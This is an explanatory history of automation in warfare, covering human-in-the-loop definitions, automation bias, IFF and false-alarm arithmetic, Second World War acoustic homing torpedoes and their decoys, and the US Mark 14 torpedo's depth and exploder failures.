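# A century of human reliance on machines in warfare, from acoustic torpedoes to fighter avionics and targeting software

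## Which parts of an attack can be handed to a machine?

Automation in weapons means that a device does some part of an attack that a sailor, gunner or pilot would otherwise do. It may hold a torpedo on course, work out where a gun should point, report an approaching aircraft or give the order to fire. Such devices are older than the computer. In the Baltic during the Crimean War of the 1850s, Russia laid sea mines that exploded when a ship touched them, and a torpedo that kept its own depth followed within fifteen years. In the twentieth century, radar, digital computers and homing weapons (weapons that steer themselves towards a signal from the target, such as sound, heat or a radar echo) took over more of the work. Some air-defence systems can now carry out an attack, from the first radar echo to the explosion, without a human order.

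People still had a role in nearly all of these systems. They chose when to switch the machine on, watched its displays and accepted or refused its advice, often without being able to see the target themselves. How well this worked depended partly on the machine and partly on what its users believed about it, so the subject involves psychology as much as engineering.

### The steps of an attack

Most attacks on a ship, aircraft or vehicle go through six steps: detect an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, aim the weapon, guide the weapon and detonate the charge. Soldiers call such a sequence the kill chain. Some weapons skip a step (nobody guides an ordinary shell after it leaves the gun), and others combine two. Machines took over the steps in roughly reverse order, except that the decision to fire came last. The dates below are approximate and mark first wide use; prototypes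 usually came earlier.

| Step | Machine | First wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Detonate | Contact mine | 1850s–1860s |
| Guide: hold a depth | Pressure valve and pendulum in a torpedo | 1870s |
| Guide: hold a direction | Gyroscope in a torpedo | Late 1890s |
| Aim | Mechanical fire-control computers on warships | 1910s |
| Detect | Radar | Around 1940 |
| Identify | Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange | 1940s |
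| Guide: follow the target | Torpedo that homes on sound | 1943 |
| Decide | Air-defence weapons with an automatic mode | 1980s |

Fire control, in the fourth row, is the measuring and calculating that tells a gun, bomb or missile where and when to be released.

The contact mine came first because its task was the simplest. In one early pattern, the ship's hull crushed a glass tube of acid, which ignited a chemical mixture that fired the powder. A mine also crudely automates target detection and the decision to attack, but it explodes under friendly and hostile ships alike. Which ships it hits therefore depends on where the minelayer puts it and who has a chart of its location.

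A torpedo that runs slightly too deep passes under its target. Robert Whitehead, an English engineer working on the Adriatic coast, addressed this in the late 1860s. Sea water pressed on a disc, a spring pressed back, and any difference between the two forces moved the horizontal rudders. With this mechanism alone, the torpedo kept running too deep and then too shallow. Whitehead added a pendulum, which swung when the nose tilted and corrected the rudders before the torpedo had strayed far from its set depth. From the mid-1890s, a gyroscope corrected the torpedo's direction. A spinning wheel keeps its axis pointing one way, so when the torpedo turned off its launch heading, the angle between hull and wheel worked a valve, and compressed air moved the vertical rudders to steer it back.

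Neither device sensed the target. Both held the torpedo to settings a person had chosen before launch, so a ship that turned in time escaped. An operator instead steered the American Lay torpedo of 1872 by sending electrical signals down a cable. The magazine publisher HistoryNet counts it among the earliest guided weapons but says it did not work very well. Preset guidance lasted longer at first, and the Kettering Bug, a small pilotless American flying bomb that flew in 1918, also used a gyroscope to hold its course.

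### Who gives the order to fire

The decision step needs its own terms, which an imaginary air-defence battery helps define. The battery has a radar, a computer, some missile launchers and a crew in a windowless cabin. An aircraft flies straight at it at 250 metres per second. The missiles can hit targets between 10 and 40 kilometres away, so the crew has two minutes to act while the aircraft covers those 30 kilometres. The computer has tracked the aircraft and labelled it hostile.

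With a person **in the loop**, the computer displays the label and may recommend a launch, but it fires a missile only if the operator authorises it. If the operator hesitates or is busy answering a radio call, no missile is launched.

With a person **on the loop**, also called supervisory control, the computer signals that it will engage and begins the engagement, which the operator can cancel. The crew may be the same people looking at the same screen as in the first arrangement, but if they do nothing, the missile now launches and destroys an aircraft that would previously have been spared.

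In **automatic mode**, a weapon system carries out an engagement without a separate human order to fire. The term describes how the equipment is set, not what role the crew has. A crew can be on the loop only if the battery is in automatic mode, but the same setting can also put them out of the loop altogether. A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second, for example, covers the same 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. If the operator cannot notice the track, understand it, doubt it and find the right control in that time, the crew is not really supervising the engagement.

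Real equipment lets operators choose the level of automation with a switch. The US Army's Patriot battery, for instance, has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years around Army air defence, treats control as a continuum from fully manual work to full autonomy. He reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people cannot intervene.

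American policy uses different categories. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons as having a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop, although the Pentagon did not write its policy in those terms. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that the policy neither required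 a "human in the loop" nor contained the phrase.

In a semi-autonomous system, a machine may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The operator has to make only the choice of target. A person can therefore be properly in the loop even if every fact behind that choice came from the machine.

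To count as semi-autonomous, a "fire and forget" homing missile must also be launched with tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, switches on. An operator may select a group of targets, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this with an invented case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt them one by one as "the formation".

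The same article describes the Altius drones of the American firm Anduril. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which is in-the-loop control. Classifying a weapon therefore requires knowing which setting the unit used and under what orders, as well as what the hardware is.

These rules are changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In targeting doctrine revised that April, the American military expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the imaginary battery, the human would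 move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a user's belief that the machine will perform as needed, while reliance is acting on the machine's output or actions. In *Trust in automation*, a research review, Lee and See call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and warn that treating them as one thing causes much confusion.

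Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. An operator who doubts the computer's label may still act on it and fire when 20 seconds remain and there is nothing else to go on. Another may trust an automatic tracker but never engage it because switching it on takes longer than the emergency allows. An investigator who learns that a crew followed its machine therefore cannot yet conclude that the crew trusted it.

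People can rely on a machine too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names that researchers still use. They called it "misuse" when people rely on a machine in circumstances it cannot handle or stop monitoring it, and "disuse" when they neglect or switch off a machine that would have helped them. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army's research laboratory, starts from the finding that misuse and disuse are both common among operators. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers or managers automate a task without regard for the people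 who must do whatever is left over.

Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how well it matches what the machine can do, rather than by its amount. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's abilities and distrust when it falls short. Trust can also be more or less specific. The crew of the imaginary battery might be right to trust the radar's measurement of range but wrong to place as much trust in the label "hostile", which rests on a chain of inferences. A crew that judges only the system as a whole cannot make that distinction.

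Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts, or the lack of them, instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt, as when the screen marks a returning friendly bomber as hostile and the crew shoots it down. The study cites a civilian case in which the British Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on the evidence of a faulty accounting system. An error of omission is missing something because the machine gave no prompt, as when the computer drops a low-flying missile from the display and nobody acts on the lookout's telephone call. The *Royal Majesty* is another example, since no alarm alerted the officers to the drift.

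A crew that follows a machine's wrong label may still be making the best choice available if the machine has usually been right and they have no other evidence in the cabin. After an accident, it is fair to call the crew biased if they had contrary evidence, or the means and time to check, and relied on the machine's output instead.

### How a radio question identifies a friend

Radar shows how far away an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is. Air forces began using identification friend or foe (IFF) systems in the Second World War to help identify aircraft. A ground station, ship or aircraft sends a coded pattern of radio pulses towards the unknown object, and a transponder (a combined receiver and transmitter) aboard the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. The direction of the antenna that sent the pulses and the delay before the reply show which radar echo the reply belongs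 to.

A fixed code would soon be worthless, because an enemy could record and replay it. Modern military IFF therefore encrypts the exchange. Each interrogation is different, and only a transponder loaded with the current secret key can produce the correct reply. Civil aircraft also carry transponders, which send an unencrypted reply containing the aircraft's altitude and a number, usually one that air traffic control has assigned. That reply is useful but weaker evidence, because a hostile aircraft can carry a civil transponder.

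A correct encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is strong evidence of a friend, since only friends should hold the key. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, which carries no military key, or a friend whose transponder has failed, whose crew loaded yesterday's key or switched the set off to avoid giving away their position, or whose wing blocks the antenna in a turn. Faulty equipment on the interrogating side or interference between the two may also be to blame. There is no reply that means "hostile", because an enemy has no reason to send one. IFF can rule out some aircraft as hostile, but the crew has to judge the rest by speed, height, route, flight plans and, where possible, by sight.

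### Why most warnings of a rare threat are wrong

A silent transponder or a hostile label should worry a crew more when there are more hostile aircraft in the area. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft and 1 hostile one fly over the battery in a week, and that the detector flags 99% of hostile aircraft and 1% of friendly ones.

- Friendly aircraft flagged: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- Hostile aircraft flagged: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
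- Share of flags that are right: 0.99 ÷ 10.99, or about 9%

Suppose a detector classifies 99% of both hostile and friendly aircraft correctly. In a sky with 1 hostile aircraft and 1,000 friendly ones, it would raise about 11 flags, 10 of them on friendly aircraft. These false alarms come from the number of friendly aircraft, not a malfunction, and the maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. With 100 hostile aircraft and 100 friendly ones, the same detector would produce 99 correct flags and 1 false one. A crew that learned to trust its flags during a mass attack would be dangerously wrong to trust them as much a month later, when the enemy had stopped flying.

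IFF does no better by the same arithmetic. If 2% of the 1,000 friendly aircraft fail to reply and the hostile aircraft never does, the crew sees 21 silent aircraft, 20 of them friendly.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described the same problem in automated warnings generally. When the danger is rare, even very sensitive detectors set to a strict threshold give mostly false warnings, and operators often come to respond slowly or not at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies this to cars, where a driver might go years between real emergencies. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and put much of the blame on designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is. A battery crew that ignored every flag would be right ten times out of eleven, but the one hostile aircraft it ignored would bomb the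 battery.

Designers can make the detector stricter, but with a given sensor, a stricter threshold normally lets more hostile aircraft through. For half its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft while still catching nearly every hostile one. A second check helps more. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, the 10 wrongly flagged friends fall to 0.1 on average, and about nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct. But unrelated mistakes are hard to arrange. A second operator who confirms the flag by looking at the same radar track on another screen adds almost nothing.

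## How did the first sound-guided torpedoes find their targets?

In 1943 Germany and the United States brought into service torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, so they could follow a ship that turned, which Whitehead's torpedoes could not. They used passive acoustic homing, meaning the torpedo sent out no signal of its own. Designers had discussed the idea since early in the century, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, a history from an American association that supports the submarine service. They could not seriously try to build it until the mid-1930s, when electronics had improved enough.

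### From propeller noise to rudder

A fast-turning propeller lowers the pressure of the water beside its blades until bubbles form, and the bubbles make a loud noise as they collapse. Engineers call this cavitation. A homing torpedo picks up the noise with hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. American analysts described the German arrangement in *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of the Navy study that Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) edited, *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*. In one captured model, a rubber horn pointed each of two hydrophones 30 degrees to its own side of the nose. Steering then went in a cycle:

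1. The noise reaches both hydrophones, which turn it into voltages.
2. A circuit compares the two voltages.
3. If the left one is stronger by a set margin, the rudder goes over to the left.
4. The nose swings past the target, the right voltage becomes stronger, and the rudder goes over to the right.

The torpedo steered by comparing the sound received on its two sides, so it weaved towards the ship. Designers used this comparison because loudness alone gives no direction, and because a ship's signal is far stronger at 50 metres than at a kilometre. The captured torpedoes needed a difference of only about 2 decibels to steer, meaning about 60% more sound power on one side than the other. With such a small margin, an amplifier that was slightly too strong on one side would have steered the torpedo wrongly. Early designers found it hard to balance two amplifiers, so they used one and switched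 it between the hydrophones, 108 times a second in the German case.

The torpedo's own noise limited how far away it could detect a ship. The hydrophones picked up its propellers, its motor and the water rushing past its hull, and a distant ship's noise could steer the torpedo only if it stood out above that background. The American analysts assumed that sound pressure halves when the distance doubles. On that assumption, a torpedo whose own noise pressure doubles must be at half the distance to detect the same ship. Since this noise rises steeply with speed, designers had to make torpedoes slower to increase their homing range. Germany's standard electric torpedo ran at 30 knots (a knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour), and its homing torpedoes were considerably slower.

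Slower ships were also harder to find because they made less noise. A torpedo had to come about five times closer to detect a ship at 7 knots than at 15.

### Germany's T4 and T5

The German navy built the 20-knot T4 *Falke* (falcon) to attack merchant ships, which were slow enough for it to catch. Its successor, the T5 *Zaunkönig* (wren), ran at 24½ knots and was meant for the warships escorting a convoy. The British called it the Gnat. According to the naval weapons site NavWeaps, the T5's designers tuned it to the noise of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots, while the U-boat site Uboataces gives 12 to 19. A slower escort might be too quiet for it, and a faster one could outrun it.

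Escorts had been hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes because they were small, fast and agile, and often came straight at the U-boat, showing only a narrow bow. But their speed made them easier for a homing torpedo to detect, because a faster ship was louder.

A U-boat fired the T5 like any other torpedo, on a gyroscope course that would meet the target. After a safety run, the hydrophones could take over. U-boat Archive's *Wiring Diagram of T-5* marks the magnet that cut out the gyroscope when acoustic steering began. The torpedo then pointed at the propellers' current position without aiming ahead of the ship, so its path curved round behind it. Its minimum turning radius was about 73 metres, and many torpedoes fired from ahead would miss on the first pass, circle, and come up again from astern.

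This is why the T5 tended to strike the stern. Sternhell and Thorndike record that 63% of probable T5 hits on antisubmarine ships were near the stern, where the crew could often contain the damage. Only 44% of these probable hits sank the ship, compared with 84% of hits by other torpedoes. On merchant ships, the T5 and other torpedoes had nearly the same sinking rate (79% and 82%).

The Allies were unsure how close the torpedo had to be to home on a ship. *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a wartime British assessment in the U-boat Archive, put the torpedo's homing range at about 270 metres against an escort doing 15 knots and its total run at about 5.5 kilometres. When the US Navy ran captured T5s against a ship doing 16 knots, one steered straight for it from 550 metres, and another turned towards it at nearly 1,400 metres. The analysts could not say whether the longer figure was a fluke.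 Sea conditions and differences between ships made any estimate uncertain by a factor of three.

U-boats first used the T5 in strength on 20–22 September 1943, against convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 in the North Atlantic. They sank three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged another escort. Allied analysts credited acoustic torpedoes with at least two of the sunken escorts and the damaged one, far fewer than the German command claimed. German records list 464 T5s fired and 77 hits over the whole war, or one hit in six, according to Gregory's *Surface Ships defences*. NavWeaps gives a figure of about 640 used, which would make the hit rate one in eight. By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had counted 51 probable hits.

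### The towed noisemaker

A torpedo that steers towards the loudest propeller will also steer towards any louder noise. The British and American navies already had a suitable noisemaker for setting off acoustic mines, which explode at the sound of a ship. A ship towed two parallel steel bars, and the water flowing between them made them clatter together. The British adapted this into Foxer, a pair of noisemakers towed about 180 metres behind an escort and 90 metres apart. They aimed to make it 20 decibels louder than the ship, or a hundred times the sound power. The Americans had FXR, normally a single noisemaker, and the Canadians had CAT. *FXR to Nixie* (2019), a history of torpedo decoys, disputes the common account that these were copies of one British invention and treats them as three families of equipment.

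Whether one noisemaker was enough depended on how well the torpedo's hydrophones detected sound from behind. Once a torpedo overtook the noisemaker, the ship was ahead of it. If the hydrophones picked up almost nothing from behind, the torpedo could then home in on the ship's propellers. With two noisemakers side by side, a torpedo passing over one still had the other off to its side, and the sound of that second noisemaker would turn it away from the ship.

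In 1943 the Allies had to decide whether one noisemaker was enough without having a torpedo to examine. Prisoners said that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides. This was false, but it supported using a single noisemaker. American analysts used templates to draw hundreds of possible torpedo tracks and concluded that one noisemaker would probably be enough. They chose FXR partly because Foxer was hard to make and handle. In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that their hydrophones were 42 decibels less sensitive astern than in the best direction, a larger difference than the analysts had assumed.

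The Navy then tested the torpedoes in the water. In 20 runs that October, the later FXR model gave good protection because the torpedoes weaved so widely near the noisemaker that none passed straight over it. Nobody could explain the weaving until after the war. At close range, the sharp peaks in the clatter raised the margin needed to move the rudder from 2 or 3 decibels to over 12, so the rudder stayed hard over and the torpedo kept turning. FXR therefore worked partly because of a quirk in the German circuit that FXR's designers hadn't known about.

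A torpedo approaching from almost dead ahead could still hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker, as one fired from 11 degrees off the bow did in the trials. The Navy told escorts to keep a U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow.

Towing a Foxer noisemaker protected an escort but made it harder for the ship to hunt submarines. The tow made the ship harder to turn, and Gregory says that Foxer was inadequate above 15 knots. The noise interfered with the sonar the escort used to find the U-boat, and warned the U-boat that an escort was coming. The first sets were awkward to put into the water and wore out quickly. The later FXR could be towed at 8 to 25 knots, but it still interfered with sonar. Crews usually couldn't tell when the noisemaker had worked, because a torpedo that followed it usually gave no sign.

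The wartime figures are too incomplete to show how many ships were saved by towing a noisemaker. Of 32 probable T5 hits on antisubmarine ships, 22 were on ships that probably had no countermeasure in use, 3 were on ships going slower than 9 knots, and 7 were on ships towing a noisemaker. Calculating the protection would also require knowing how many ships were towing one when a U-boat fired and missed, but the Allies had almost no record of misses. The Allies also received reports that U-boat captains had orders not to fire a T5 near a noisemaker unless they were almost in the target's wake. If so, noisemakers prevented some attacks altogether. Germany developed a modified torpedo, the T11, which NavWeaps describes as less influenced by the Foxer noisemaker.

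### The Mark 24 "mine"

The American homing torpedo was designed to attack submarines. Scientists, engineers and naval officers met at Harvard in December 1941 to plan a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop, and 17 months later it sank its first U-boat. The Navy called it the Mark 24 mine to hide what it was, though its makers called it FIDO. It was 2.1 metres long and carried 42 kilograms of explosive, less than a sixth of the charge in a standard German torpedo.

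A submarine can be above or below the torpedo as well as to one side, so the designers placed four hydrophones around the middle of the hull: left, right, top and bottom. The hull blocked sound from the far side, so each hydrophone was most sensitive in its own direction. One circuit compared left with right to move the vertical rudder, and another compared top with bottom to move the horizontal one. Until the noise was strong enough, a pressure gauge and a pendulum held the torpedo at a fixed depth, much as in Whitehead's design. The Mark 24 turned its rudder further when the difference between the two sides was greater, but Harvard's tests showed that simply turning the rudder all the way would have worked equally well.

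It was slow, at 12 knots, and its battery lasted about 10 minutes. An aircraft might drop one 500 metres behind a submerged U-boat moving away at 7 knots, near its top underwater speed.

- Closing speed: 12 − 7 = 5 knots, or 2.572 metres per second
- Time to close the gap: 500 ÷ 2.572 = about 194 seconds
- Distance the torpedo runs: 6.17 × 194 = about 1,200 metres

The torpedo's battery could carry it three times that distance. In a full 10-minute run, it could close a gap of about 1,540 metres on the same submarine. But if the U-boat stayed on the surface at 17 knots, it would pull away at 5 knots, and after 194 seconds the gap would have grown from 500 to 1,000 metres.

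A U-boat could therefore escape by staying on the surface, where it was exposed to bombs and gunfire, or improve its chances by moving slowly and quietly underwater. But its captain had to know about the weapon to choose either tactic. Naval historian Norman Polmar wrote in the Naval Submarine League's *More on FIDO* (1996) that the German U-boat command apparently did not learn of the Mark 24 until after the war.

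The most widely repeated record of the Mark 24's use comes from a US Navy study of August 1946. According to the figures reproduced in Wikipedia (2008), aircraft launched 340 of the torpedoes, 204 of them at submarines, sinking 37 and damaging another 18. Some accounts mistakenly give 68 sunk. The error comes from a 1996 article for the Naval Submarine League, in which the torpedo engineer Tom Pelick added 31 sinkings by the US Navy to 37 by "other" Allied forces, although the 37 already included the American 31. Polmar's letter repeated the total of 68, and another letter printed with it included a calculation that the Mark 24 had sunk 28% of the U-boats destroyed by aircraft alone in the Atlantic.

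The League's later histories support the lower number. One gives 37 in all, and *Torpedoes First in Anger* counts 31 submarines sunk by American forces, 26 German and 5 Japanese. Subtracting the 5 Japanese boats from 37 means the Mark 24 sank at most 32 of the 221 U-boats in the letter's calculation, or about 14%, half the share claimed.

The Mark 24's success rate for all the Allies was 18%, nearly twice the 9.5% that Polmar gives for aircraft depth charges, though aircrews did not use the two weapons in identical conditions. Polmar's figure of 22% for the Mark 24 is the American rate alone (31 out of 142). The rate for the British and others was about 10%. The sources disagree over whether these totals count torpedoes or attacks, and some attacks used more than one torpedo.

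### What the crew decided and what it gave up

A U-boat captain still chose the ship, when to fire, and the T5 torpedo's initial course and depth. He also chose one of three settings. For an approaching target, he set the T5 to keep circling if it lost the noise, which gave it another chance after a miss. For a target moving away, he set it to return to its gyroscope course, because circling would leave it too far behind. The third setting switched off the acoustic steering, so the T5 ran as an ordinary torpedo.

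Once the torpedo had left the tube, the commander could not correct its course, call it back or control which ship it finally chased. Loudness and direction did not identify the source of a sound, so a T5 fired at an escort would follow a merchant ship or a noisemaker if that produced the stronger signal. Harvard's engineers lost an early Mark 24 prototype when it turned towards a distant fishing boat during a test. A fisherman found it on the sea bed after the war, with its homing system still in working order.

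An aircraft's crew knew even less about what happened after the drop. Allied pilots called the Mark 24 "Wandering Annie". In an attack on U-1107, one entered the water 73 metres from the submarine but ran for three minutes before striking it, apparently because it failed to detect the submarine's noise at first and began a circular search.

Under the present American condition for semi-autonomous homing weapons, the seeker should as far as possible have only the chosen target in view. An aircraft attacking a lone submarine in the open ocean could come close to meeting that condition, but a U-boat firing into a convoy could not, because other ships were near its target.

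### Keeping the torpedo away from its own side

To keep it from homing on the propellers of the U-boat that fired it, the T5 ran straight for some distance before its hydrophones could steer it. Sources differ on the distance. The British guessed 640 metres in their wartime assessment, WW2DB, an online history of the war, gives 400, and according to Uboataces the Germans shortened it to 250. The best evidence, a German firing table that the Allies recovered from a U-boat scuttled off India, implies 500 metres. Its instructions also required captains to fire from far enough away that the target's propellers would still be at least 200 metres ahead of the torpedo when the straight run ended.

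Even after a straight run, a torpedo that missed might endanger the U-boat by circling back within range. According to WW2DB, captains had standing orders to dive to 60 metres and stop their engines after firing. This took the U-boat below the torpedo and silenced the boat's propellers. The crew could not watch the attack through the periscope at that depth, so they judged the result by the sound of explosions, which is one reason they claimed too many hits.

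Some historians suspect that U-972 was sunk by one of its own T5 torpedoes. WW2DB describes this as speculation, and it may remain so because the submarine disappeared with its whole crew.

The Mark 24 had a depth limit instead. If it rose above about 12 metres, control switched back from the hydrophones to the pressure gauge, which sent it down again. This protected surface ships, but also any U-boat that stayed on the surface. The Americans reversed the arrangement for the Mark 27, a version that their submarines fired at escorts. It stayed above a set depth while the submarine that fired it waited below. Of the 106 fired at escorts, 33 hit, sinking 24 ships and damaging 9.

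Besides the depth limit, Allied commanders barred aircraft from dropping homing torpedoes while working with surface ships hunting the same submarine. This made the weapon safer and also more effective, because the ships' propellers would have drowned out the submarine's. Even so, a homing torpedo once chased the British escort carrier HMS *Biter*.

### Active homing

A submarine that stopped its engines made almost no sound for a passive torpedo to follow. Active homing solved this problem. The torpedo sent out pulses of sound, as a ship's sonar does, and steered towards the echo. The hard part was fitting a sonar set, built with the vacuum tubes of the time, into less than two cubic feet of the torpedo. The American Mark 32 made its first successful active-homing run in February 1944. It sent a pulse every 0.7 seconds. Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres per second, so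 an echo could return before the next pulse only if the target was within about 500 metres.

Echoes also came back from the surface, the sea bed and irregularities in the water, and a torpedo could steer towards these as if they were a submarine. Because such echoes fade quickly, designers blocked the receiver for a moment after each pulse, then increased its sensitivity as later, fainter echoes arrived. The Navy cancelled the Mark 32 when the war ended, after ten trial models, but bought about 3,300 of a modified version from 1950. It also kept passive torpedoes. The Mark 34, an improved Mark 24, served from 1948 to 1958, according to NavWeaps.

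Torpedoes with active homing could still be too slow to catch their targets. According to a NavWeaps essay on the postwar designs, the small Mark 43 ran at about 14 knots and sometimes exhausted its battery while chasing a fleeing submarine from behind. The larger Mark 35 did much worse in trials where the target submarine's crew could hear it coming and turn away than in earlier tests against targets on fixed courses. On one run, the sonar operators heard it hit something solid that was not the target submarine. Participants wondered whether a foreign submarine had been spying on the exercise, and the review board declared the run invalid.

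Later torpedoes combined the two methods, using passive homing to find the target and active homing for the attack. Some also restored part of the control that crews had given up in 1943. Germany had tried steering a torpedo through a wire in 1944, with poor results. France's current F21 has a fibre-optic cable that sends information to the submarine and lets it change the torpedo's path during the run. According to the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *F 21 Heavy Torpedo*, it can also find its target without the cable, so crews can still choose not to guide it after firing.

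## How did navies learn whether their torpedoes worked?

A torpedo that fails leaves little evidence. If a captain fires and hears nothing, he may have misjudged the target's speed, or the torpedo may have swerved, passed under the ship or struck it without exploding. Hearing an explosion doesn't prove that the torpedo hit, either. During the Second World War, the American navy dismissed its captains' correct reports that their torpedoes didn't work. The German navy accepted mistaken reports from its captains that their torpedoes were working.

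### A gauge and a recorder with the same error

The Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines, ran at 46 knots. A gyroscope held its course, and a pressure gauge and pendulum held its depth. No submarine had fired one in combat before December 1941. It had three faults: it ran too deep, its magnetic exploder was unreliable, and its contact firing pin jammed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The navy took until the autumn of 1943 to find and correct all three.

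One of the two causes of the depth fault was weight. The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the navy's weapons, had raised the explosive charge from 230 to 303 kilograms. For test shots, testers replaced the warhead with a head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo would float. This head no longer weighed the same as the warhead, so the tests did not show how deep a live torpedo would run.

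The other cause, as Frederick Milford explains in his torpedo history for the Naval Submarine League, was the flow of water. In still water, the pressure on a torpedo's hull depends only on its depth. At speed, the flow raises the pressure at the nose and lowers it along much of the hull. The Mark 14's gauge was near the tail, where the pressure was too low, so it registered too shallow a depth and the rudders steered the torpedo down. At 45 knots, the extra pressure on the nose equals that of 27 metres of water, so a reading that was low by only a ninth of that would put the torpedo 3 metres too deep. The error grows with the square of the speed, so it is nearly twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

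The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked the depth with a recorder inside the test head. Like the torpedo's depth control, the recorder measured water pressure, and the flow of water past the torpedo lowered the pressure at both instruments by almost the same amount. Their depth measurements therefore matched but were wrong. Engineers found the recorder accurate in still water because the error appeared only when the torpedo was moving.

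Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which could have revealed the true depth. But nets sagged in a current, and when a net and the recorder disagreed, the staff discounted the net, according to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, an online copy of the Bureau's history. In exercises at sea, crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody asked how far under they went. In 1938, some destroyers' torpedoes surfaced off California with mud on their noses, after running in 27 metres of water. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

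### The net at Albany

In October 1941, Newport's tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran 1.2 metres too deep, but the submarine commands did not learn of this until the following spring. By then, captains on patrol suspected a larger error. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of submarines in the Southwest Pacific in mid-1942, decided to measure the error without the Bureau's approval. On 20 June, his crews hung a fishing net across Frenchman's Bay at Albany, in Western Australia, and the submarine USS *Skipjack* fired at it.

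Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* gives the results of three shots with unarmed torpedoes that weighed the same as live ones. Two torpedoes set to run at a depth of 3 metres went through a net at 7.6 and 5.5 metres. A third, set for zero, went through at 3.4 metres. On average, the torpedoes ran about 3.5 metres deeper than set.

The Bureau questioned Lockwood's method and, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, suggested that he save his scarce torpedoes. On 18 July, USS *Saury* fired five more at the net, and all ran deep. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, then intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau reported from its own tests that the Mark 14 ran 3 metres too deep. Captains could now compensate by choosing a shallower setting. The permanent repair moved the gauge's opening inside the hull, to a flooded space where the flow hardly affected the pressure.

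By the time of the Albany tests, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with little result, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. The navy had also removed a number of captains for supposed incompetence or lack of aggression. Some may have deserved to be removed, but nobody could fairly judge a captain's shooting while his torpedoes were passing under the target.

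### Faults that hid one another

The Mark 6 magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the torpedo beneath a ship, where the hull had no armour. A ship's steel distorts the earth's magnetic field. When the torpedo entered the distorted field, the change produced a voltage in a coil, which vacuum tubes amplified to release the firing pin. The method worked best where the earth's field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport, and less well near the magnetic equator, but Newport had done most of its testing at one magnetic latitude.

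In May 1926, a torpedo carrying the exploder sank an old submarine, and the navy made no more destructive tests before the war. The Bureau's history on ibiblio says the first shot sank it, but the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, an article defending the Bureau, describes two shots, one of which passed under the submarine without exploding. The navy also kept the exploder so secret that crews trained with a version that lacked the magnetic part, and most submariners did not know the real one existed until 1941.

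Because torpedoes ran too deep, many passed so far below a ship that the exploder could not be expected to work. In early 1942, the Bureau made this worse by recommending a setting 3 metres below the keel, which in practice put the torpedo 6 metres below. But sometimes two errors cancelled out, when a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath instead, the magnetic exploder set it off, and the captain recorded a hit.

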